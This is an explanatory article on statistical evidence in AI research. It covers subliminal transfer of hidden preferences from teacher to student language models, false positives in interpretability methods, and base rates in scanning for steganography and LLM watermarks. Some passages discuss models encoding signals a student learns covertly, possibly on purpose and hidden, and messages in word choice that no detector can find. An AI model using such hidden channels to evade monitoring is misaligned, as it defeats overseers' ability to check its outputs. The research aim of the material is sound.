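Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three language models.

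Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. That may be right for these open language models, but the digit networks learned from their teachers without LoRA. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

The student's system prompt matters just as much. The table shows how often rank 32 students named wolves, depending on the prompt they had in training and in the test:

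| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Neither prompt mentions animals. The ChatGPT prompt only identifies the model as ChatGPT, a helpful assistant created by OpenAI. A tester who changed the prompt after training could miss a preference that appears in nearly every answer with the original prompt.

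A negative result may therefore come from the training recipe or the test. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever protects Ministral could help developers avoid the effect, but they trained it only at rank 8. Hu and colleagues found little effect in two of Meta's Llama 3 models with the standard recipe, although their method could recover the teacher's preference from the lists. When they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the network that converts tokens into numbers, the Llama students acquired preferences too. Ministral might also acquire them with a different recipe.

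The effect extends beyond lists of random numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a generally weaker effect when teacher models wrote chess moves. They also found a stronger effect with single-digit numbers than with three-digit ones, although they had expected single digits to leave less room for a signal. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) describes transfer through paraphrases of ordinary text, with a strong effect for two of five animals, a weak one for two and no significant effect for the fifth. No human checked that the paraphrases were faithful, so some differences in meaning may have remained.

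### Whether the teacher meant to send a message

These experiments show that the lists carry information about the teacher and that training on them changes the student, but not that the teacher composed a message. The usual prompt makes this harder to judge because it tells the teacher to "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal". A teacher that deliberately put its preference into the numbers would only have been following instructions.

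But the effect doesn't require a composed message. The digit network passed on its ability through untrained spare outputs, in response to random noise, and such a network can't plan to communicate. Blank and colleagues steered teachers in random directions that represented no concept, and the students still learned those directions. In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers selected from answers that already existed.

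A teacher might still be able to strengthen the signal on purpose. To test this, researchers could remove the instruction to imbue the answers with their preference, then tell some teachers that their lists will train another model and others that their lists won't be used. If the teachers told about a student consistently passed on more of their preference, over many separately generated sets of lists, that would be the first evidence that they could influence what the student learned. Further tests would be needed to show that they were trying to hide it.

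## Meanings found in neurons and in untrained networks

The owl experiments are convincing largely because the control students did not come to favour owls. Researchers who look for concepts inside a network need a similar control, because their methods can find seemingly meaningful concepts even in an untrained network. Neuroscientists encountered a version of this problem before AI researchers did.

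### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately for a change in activity. In the salmon, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significantly more active during the photographs than at rest (p < 0.001), and some of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

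At that threshold, 8,064 tests of pure noise should give about eight false positives. Sixteen is not surprising, because the software blurs neighbouring voxels together, which makes false positives come in clumps. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 studies of this kind published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not made this correction.

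### Reading sentiment from random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its main example, the researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, a Google language model, to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

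Probes on the trained BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. With 100 random copies, p falls below 0.05 only if at most four of them do as well as the trained network. If the researchers used that customary threshold, at least five random copies must have done so at each layer.

Sentiment really is readable from a random network, so this result, unlike the salmon's voxels, would survive a correction for many tests. This is probably because even random weights give each word its own numbers, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains. The probe can then learn from its labelled examples that the numbers for "awful" go with negative reviews. In that case, the link between the word and the sentiment is in the probe, and the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

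This result means that the probe's success is not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed that advantage.

Two other probes gave more positive results. One labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. BERT's middle layers beat the random networks at this task, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. The other probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model, Pythia-160m. For this test, the researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them.

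Using the embeddings alone, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the random copies. This is very strong evidence that the trained layers add something, but it doesn't show that they add much, because the random copies varied very little. Much of what might look like a map of the world inside the network was already in the embeddings.

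### What each comparison can show

An ordinary permutation test would have missed the problem with the sentiment probe, because shuffling labels can't show where the information about sentiment came from. If the researchers had shuffled the "positive" and "negative" labels among the sentences, the probe's accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, and its accuracy on the real labels would have had a tiny p-value. A BERT with random weights would have passed the same test, because its activity does carry information about sentiment.

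| Comparison | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between the texts and their labels | The activity carries information about the label |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | Training made the information easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Whatever the later layers learned | The later layers added something to the embeddings |
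| Random rotation of a layer's activity | The role of individual neurons | The concept belongs to particular neurons |

A rotation mixes all the neurons in a layer together without losing information. A simple probe can give each neuron any weight, so it should do equally well before and after the rotation. Comparing the two is therefore useful only for claims about single neurons.

These checks go back to work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making such maps in 2018. Many of the maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, or when they used a network trained on shuffled labels. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple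 program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. People find outlines meaningful, so a map that traced a cat's ears looked like a sensible explanation whatever the network had done.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes called a control task. They assigned each word to an arbitrary category, so that "dog" might always be in category 7 and "run" in category 3. A network could not have learned these categories in training, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's category. If a probe is nearly as accurate on the control task as on real grammar, its success with grammar may also come from memorisation.

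### Concepts in random transformers

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into a much larger number of candidate concepts, called features, of which only a few are active at once. It approximates the activity x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

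Each d is a fixed pattern of activity that represents one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping almost all the z values at zero. A language model then describes each feature, for example as "words about the weather", based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good descriptions depend on training by fitting sparse autoencoders to trained and random versions of the Pythia language models. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each autoencoder feature. It was then given new examples with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgement would score 1.

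In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each word got new random numbers every time it appeared, so nothing in the network consistently corresponded to any word. The control scored close to guessing, so the scoring method doesn't give every feature a high score, and the features in the random networks must have corresponded to something real in the text.

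A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity almost perfectly, but a network needs no training to produce such a feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as we would expect if these layers represent more abstract ideas. The average score for the descriptions did not reflect this difference.

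A short calculation suggests why random networks have such features at all. Let z be a list of the words or concepts present in a text, nearly all of them zero, and let D hold the pattern for each one. The activity is then x = Dz. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so it is as sparse as before. Only the patterns change, and a sparse autoencoder can learn the new ones as easily as the old. Real networks also include steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in small simulations these seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues did not settle which of these effects matters more in full-sized models.

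The researchers found that a high average score is weak evidence for learned concepts, but they were careful not to claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. To claim that a particular feature represents deception, for example, a researcher would need to show that nothing like it appears in the random networks.

### Random baselines in 2026

Later tests suggest that the choice of measurement matters a lot. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a language model's own dimensions, without training an autoencoder, and counts a feature as found if it scores at least 0.75. With random weights, none of 175 features met this threshold in the Qwen and Gemma models tested, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. Average scores were also clearly lower with random weights. For Qwen, the average was 0.61 with random weights and 0.80 with trained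 ones. This comparison does separate trained networks from random ones, but it used only one random copy of each model. It therefore can't show how much the count would vary between copies.

Another approach is to train several autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that feature descriptions can score highly for a random GPT-2, but finds that the random network's features don't recur from one autoencoder to the next. Recurrence is therefore a useful extra check, though it wouldn't prove that the network uses a feature.

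Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they froze the patterns (the d values) at random settings, and in another they froze the part that determines which texts activate each feature. In a third, called soft-frozen, the patterns could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on the usual tests, and conclude that passing the tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

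The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, whose descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. But its patterns only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means that two patterns point the same way. A pattern can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any pattern at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random patterns in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder therefore had plenty of room to learn, so its good results are weaker evidence against the tests than they first appear.

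The fully frozen versions usually did worse than the trained autoencoder. They reproduced 58% and 60% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% for the trained one. When the rules for which texts activate a feature were random, only about 30% of features had descriptions scoring above 0.7. The exception was a test that looks for the single feature that best identifies a topic or language. At one setting, random and trained patterns both scored 0.70 on it. This is another effect of searching many candidates, because among an autoencoder's 73,728 features, some feature will match almost any concept fairly well.

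Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The task was hard because the 3,200 features shared only 100 dimensions, but when all the features were equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of them. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce the activity well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

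### One neuron with several meanings

Trained networks can also produce interpretability illusions, which are convincing explanations that don't reflect what a network computes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, and found a different pattern in each source of text. The

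 questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. The sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could easily have called this the song neuron.

To find out how common this was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had picked them. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a neuron, others held those that most activated a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all the neurons), and the rest held random sentences.

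| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show how often people see a pattern in sentences that were not selected for one. A single reader would have found a pattern in about a third of these sets, if we count half of the split decisions, so it was wise to use two readers. Readers found patterns much more often in the neurons' sentences, so those patterns were not just imagined. But they found patterns equally often in the sentences for random directions, so a striking set of sentences is no evidence that a neuron is special.

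Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near one another, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in the same direction can be about songs in one collection and battles in another. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections they used.

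Some of the neurons' meanings did hold from one collection of text to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. For 7.4% of neuron-word pairs, this happened both in the novels and in one of the Wikipedia collections. In about four-fifths of those cases, the word's frequency changed in the same direction in both, compared with about half expected if the patterns were unrelated. Testing a neuron's supposed meaning on a new collection of text is an easy way to check whether it holds up.

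### An intervention through a dormant pathway

Showing that a pattern affects the output is better evidence than showing that it looks meaningful, but such evidence can also mislead. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input, replace part of its activity with activity from another input, and see whether the output changes to match the second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a patch can produce this change through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

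They illustrate this with a three-neuron network that copies a number. For an input x, the neurons' activity is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which is x. The first neuron is disconnected, because its activity never reaches the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the number to the output.

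Suppose the input is 1 and the researchers patch in activity from a run on 5. Replacing the third neuron's activity gives the expected output of 5. Patching an equal mixture of the first two neurons also gives 5, even though neither neuron contributes to the output in normal use. The two runs differ by 4 on the first neuron and by 0 on the second, and patching the mixture splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The activity becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

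Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the model continues with "Mary". To do this, it keeps track of which name came first. Earlier research had found that one part of layer 8 played little role in this, but Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction there anyway. Patching that direction made the model act as though the names had swapped places. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed.

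| What the researchers patched | Part of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected component can't affect the output by itself, so a direction that the model uses should work about as well without it. This was true of the direction in the residual stream but not the one in layer 8. Replacing all the activity in that part of layer 8 even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Such directions are probably easy to find, because this part of the layer has 3,072 dimensions and passes on only 768, leaving at least 2,304 disconnected. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

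Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects obviously genuine directions. In the tiny network, they applied it to the third neuron, which does carry the number. Removing the disconnected component of that direction lowers the output after the patch from 5 to 1.8, so the test would classify the genuine route as an illusion.

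The objection is right about the tiny network. By the same calculation, the mixture of the first two neurons gives 2.6, so the illusory direction does better on the test than the real one. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov's team rescaled what was left of the direction to its full length, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But both directions then give 5, and both pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the real direction from the illusory one. Makelov and colleagues had already warned that the distinction is artificial in this example, because the two routes swap roles when the three neurons are described in rotated coordinates.

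The objection weakens the GPT-2 result less, because that result has other support. Earlier research had suggested that this part of layer 8 was unimportant, and patching all of it did not move the answer towards the wrong name.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the layer 8 patch was too weak to count as a finding. It made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas their own work had produced figures of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had answered this point in advance by noting that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a single part can shift the odds considerably without changing the answer. Both points are reasonable, and 4.2% alone would not justify claiming a discovery. But the objection doesn't apply to another of Makelov's experiments, in which patches changed a larger model's answers about facts, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower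 in Rome. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected component.

The remaining dispute is partly about words. Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion" because the dormant route does exist in the network. They are right about that, and someone who only wants to control the model may not care which route a patch takes. But the route matters to someone who claims to have found where the model normally stores the order of the names.

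### Two pathways that each suffice

Sometimes the evidence fits several explanations equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so the network always outputs X.

A common way to test an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and check that the network still works. If neurons A and B are exactly alike and either one alone is enough to produce output X, then "the network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all pass. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but doesn't decide between A and B. Switching off one neuron at a time is even more misleading, because the output never changes, so neither neuron seems to matter.

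More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they all fit it perfectly, but a different kind of intervention would. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so this rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A, which leaves the one that uses both.

Anyone can see which intervention to try in a network with two neurons. In a large language model, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

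Comparing the network with random ones can't identify the right explanation either. Networks with random connections would seldom copy X correctly, so all three explanations would easily beat them. The small p-value would show that the network had a mechanism worth explaining, but the two wrong explanations would get the same p-value as the right one.

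## Scanning for hidden messages and watermarks: the base-rate problem

A scan of millions of images or texts for hidden messages will flag some of them, just as a search through thousands of neurons will find some that look meaningful. If real messages are rare enough, nearly all the flags will be false, even with a good detector. A 2001 search of online images showed this on a large scale.

### Two million images from eBay

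In early 2001, news reports claimed, without verifiable evidence, that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on the internet, including on auction sites such as eBay. Provos and Honeyman tested the claim in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (2001) by analysing more than two million images linked to eBay auctions.

A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of whole numbers, and changing one of them by 1 makes no visible difference. Several free programs hid messages by overwriting the last binary digit of these numbers, which can turn a 2 into a 3 or a 3 into a 2. In an ordinary picture, 2s are usually more common than 3s. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so writing it over the last digits makes 2s and 3s about equally common. Provos and Honeyman's program, Stegdetect, looked for pairs like 2 and 3 whose counts were suspiciously close to equal.

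They first tried Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, and it gave no false alarms. When they hid messages in sample images, it missed about 2% of those hidden with a program called JSteg, 15% to 60% of those hidden with JPHide and about 60% of those hidden with OutGuess. It flagged about 17,000 of the eBay images, a little under 1%.

Most of these flags were probably false. If 1 image in 100,000 had carried a message, the whole collection would have contained only about 20 messages. The trial on 1,500 camera photographs had produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, so luck can't explain the jump to nearly 1%. The eBay images were a different kind of picture, and many were of low quality. Stegdetect also gave false alarms on a drawing and on pictures with plain backgrounds.

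The flags therefore needed a second test. The hiding programs protected each message with a password, so Provos and Honeyman tried every word in a large dictionary on each of the 15,000 images flagged for JPHide. JPHide stores a check value of at least 40 bits with the message, and a wrong password matches it about once in a trillion tries. One dictionary they used had 577,000 words, and trying that many on 15,000 images takes about 9 billion tries. The chance of an accidental match is below 1%, so a match would have been very strong evidence of a hidden message.

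As positive controls, the researchers added images with known messages to every batch. The search recovered the passwords for these images but found no genuine hidden messages.

They couldn't check the OutGuess flags in the same way, because OutGuess stores so little checkable information that a large dictionary produced possible passwords for every image. A decoder that seems to work on every image can't confirm that any of them contains a message. Critics of the Bible code found the same problem when they could make names fit *War and Peace*.

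LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* describes a further scan of a million images from internet discussion groups, about 20,000 of which looked suspicious. The researchers tried 1.8 million words and phrases on the images flagged for JSteg and JPHide and again found no hidden message.

### What the empty search rules out

Provos and Honeyman thought the most likely explanation was that hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet. Alternatively, people might have used programs that Stegdetect couldn't detect, or passwords that weren't in the dictionary. But it seemed unlikely that everyone had done so, since an earlier study had found that nearly 25% of passwords were vulnerable to guessing.

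That figure allows a rough estimate of the search's power. Suppose Stegdetect caught 40% of JPHide messages, the low end of its range in the trials, and the dictionary contained a quarter of the passwords. The search then had a 10% chance of finding any particular message. If there had been 30 messages, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so there were probably fewer than 30 JPHide messages among the two million images. If Stegdetect caught 85%, the high end, the limit falls to about 13.

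This estimate assumes that people chose their passwords independently. A single organisation with a strong password could have posted hundreds of messages without the search finding any, and the rumours were about such organisations. The search is good evidence against widespread casual use of JPHide on eBay, but weak evidence against careful use by a few people.

Others gave very different estimates. In a mailing-list post, *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall*, Wayner (2002) quotes the researcher Chet Hosmer as saying that about 1 eBay picture in 100,000 looked suspicious and that 1 file in 15 to 20 million held what he believed was a real hidden message. By those figures, only 1 suspicious picture in 150 to 200 held a message. Two million images would have contained about 0.1 messages on average, so Provos and Honeyman would probably have found nothing even with a perfect detector. Wayner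 also mentions a figure of 0.6%, roughly 100,000 times Hosmer's rate for hidden messages, and complains that no examples were available for either. Without examples, nobody could tell which rate was closer to the truth.

### A watermark with a known key

Detection is much easier for someone who knows exactly what signal to look for. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues designed such a signal in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) to let people recognise text from a particular language model.

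Before the model chooses each token, the previous token seeds a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, then chooses as usual. The bonus makes green tokens more likely when several words would fit, but makes almost no difference when only one would, so predictable text carries little of the watermark. The lists can also depend on a secret key, and anyone with the key can recreate them and count the green tokens without access to the model.

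People who write without the key use green tokens only by chance. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens should have about γT green ones. The test statistic measures how far the actual number, G, is above this, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. We would expect 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the text has 75, z is 25/6.1, or about 4.1. On a normal curve, the chance of a z at least that high is about 2 in 100,000, so a million unmarked texts would give about 20 false alarms.

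The real number of false alarms would be higher even if the tokens were independent. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and the normal curve slightly underestimates its upper end. The exact chance of 75 or more is about 6 in 100,000, or about 60 false alarms per million texts.

This is still a far better detector than Stegdetect. With these settings and a threshold of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens. If 1 text in 10,000 had the watermark, a scan of a million texts would find about 99 of the 100 marked texts and raise about 60 false alarms. Most flags would then be real, but nearly all would be false if only 1 text in a million had the watermark.

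### Repeated phrases

Both calculations treat each token as a separate toss of the coin, which is wrong for repeated phrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama". If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time, so repeating the name adds no new tosses.

Suppose 40 of the 200 tokens in an unmarked text are bullet marks that follow a line break. Under one key in four, the bullet mark is green after a line break, so all 40 count as green. The other 160 tokens add about 40 more, so G is about 80 and z is 4.9. Allowing for chance variation in the other tokens, about 21% of keys would give this text a z above 4, a false alarm rate thousands of times higher than the formula predicts.

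Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested only about 500 unmarked texts at each setting, too few to check a predicted false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten keys each, for a total of a million tests. False alarms were much more common than the formula predicted. One passage, about a genus of insects called thrips, repeated the same tokens so often that its p-value was 10⁻²¹.

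Fernandez and colleagues made two corrections. They replaced the normal curve with the exact binomial probability:

p = Σ (T choose k) γᵏ(1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = G to k = T

This reduced the gap but did not close it, because the binomial formula also assumes independent tokens. They then skipped repeats, counting each combination of a token and the tokens that determine its green list only once. In the example above, the 40 bullet marks would count as one token in both G and T. With both corrections, false alarms matched the predicted rate almost perfectly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended skipping repeats but had not measured how much this helped.

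Another remedy is to make the green list depend on several previous tokens, since longer sequences repeat less often. But replacing one word then changes the green lists for several later tokens, so the watermark survives editing less well.

Unmarked text from language models has the same problem. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compares the z-scores of 4,000 such texts with the normal curve and finds maximum gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points. These gaps can occur anywhere on the curve, but false alarms come only from its upper end, so the figures don't show how many extra alarms to expect. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that relying on z-scores leads to more false alarms than expected.

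### Testing for a watermark without the key

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). A European Union law has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, and Anthropic says every Claude model released after that date uses a version of SynthID-Text. Neither company has published its detector's calibration, so outsiders can't work out how many false alarms to expect. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) notes that SynthID-Text's detector can also return "uncertain". This could prevent some false accusations, but people still need to know how often the other two verdicts are wrong.

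Someone without the key can't check whether a particular text is watermarked, but can try to find out whether a model uses a watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues did this with a permutation test in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). They asked models to complete sentences such as "I bought 3 3 3" with a random choice from four fruits, and collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits.

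In a green-list watermark, the tokens just before the choice determine which fruits get the bonus. Changing the digit should therefore shift the choice in the same way whatever the opening. The researchers shuffled the 90 results to see how often such agreement would arise by chance.

They also designed tests for two other kinds of watermark. In typical runs on open models, each test detected the kind it was meant for and gave no false alarms on unmarked models. They then ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, so they found no evidence of a watermark in any of these models. No company had said that these models had one.

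In September 2026, Desyatirikov (*Watermark Claims Under Test*) tried ten versions of the fruit test on Claude Fable 5.1, which its maker says has a watermark. None detected it. SynthID-Text doesn't use green lists, but like them it ties the model's preferences to the preceding tokens, and Gloaguen and colleagues had detected SynthID-Text in models they had marked themselves.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the sequence of tokens just before it has already occurred. If Claude's version counts the prompt as earlier text, the digits in the prompt have already occurred, and the model chooses its fruit without the watermark. When Desyatirikov made SynthID-Text count the prompt in this way on a small open model, the test statistic fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model, although the watermark was still active. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether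 Claude works this way.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so the model had to write out a 40-digit number that appeared in the prompt only with spaces between its digits. On Fable, changing the last digit shifted the chance of choosing a particular fruit by up to 57 percentage points. The shifts were 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time.

Despite the apparent detection, the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of 59 points with 40-digit numbers, so a model's ordinary preferences can produce an effect just as large. Shuffling the digits can show that the choice depends on the digit, but not that a watermark is the reason.

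Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic's list showed the other two Claude models as watermarked. Desyatirikov retested them, and one now had a shift as large as Fable's, without any refusals. Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes many differences that could have explained the Fable result, though Anthropic may have changed something else at the same time. The earlier failures mean that the negative results for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini are weak evidence that those models had no watermark.

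### Odd spaces in ChatGPT's text

In April 2025, people noticed odd space characters in ChatGPT's text, and some claimed they were a hidden watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training.

Anyone could confirm that the characters were there by inspecting the text's character codes. But special spaces also have ordinary uses, such as keeping a number on the same line as its unit, and a model could learn these from carefully typeset documents. If that is why they appeared, they should mostly be where a typesetter would put them, whereas a watermark should put many of them elsewhere, in positions that follow some rule.

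OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own product, and counting where the spaces appear would be better evidence. The spaces would also make a poor watermark, because anyone could remove them with find-and-replace. People's documents contain such spaces too, so finding one doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the text.

Anthropic has said that its watermark adds no hidden characters. This is one of the few claims about the watermark that outsiders can check directly, and inspections so far support it, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

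### False alarms in a recent detector

Messages hidden in invisible characters are easy to scan for, but messages hidden in word choice are much harder to find. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, measured the difference with 104 responses from two open language models. They made three more versions of each response, one with a message hidden in invisible characters, one in the choice among likely next tokens, and one in the choice of synonyms.

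They combined a scanner for suspicious characters with a statistical detector for the other two methods. When either flagged a text, they removed the characters or had a language model reword it, and then checked whether the receiver could still recover the whole message. The table gives the results at two settings of the statistical detector:

| Out of 104 | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
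| Clean responses flagged | 1 | 35 |
| Messages in invisible characters blocked | 104 | 104 |
| Messages in token choices blocked | 51 | 104 |
| Messages in synonyms blocked | 1 | 72 |

Rewording blocked 103 of the 104 synonym messages when the researchers applied it to every text. The weak point was the detector, which didn't flag most of those messages at the strict setting.

At the strict setting, the detector flagged 157 texts, and 156 of them had a hidden message. It was right so often partly because three quarters of the texts in the experiment had a message, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. If only 1 text in 10,000 had a message and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 1 flag in 190 would be correct.

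The false positive rate is uncertain, because one false alarm in 104 texts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have to test about 30,000 clean texts and get no false alarms.

### Messages that no scan can find

At the strict setting, the detector flagged texts with synonym messages no more often than clean texts, so a flag was no evidence of such a message. The sensitive setting distinguished them better. But a sender could hide a message so well that no detector could find it at any setting.

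Cachin's definition of secure steganography makes this limit precise. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent source produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a source with hidden messages produces it. Cachin measured the difference between the two sources by their relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum covers every possible text. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the hiding method is then perfectly secure.

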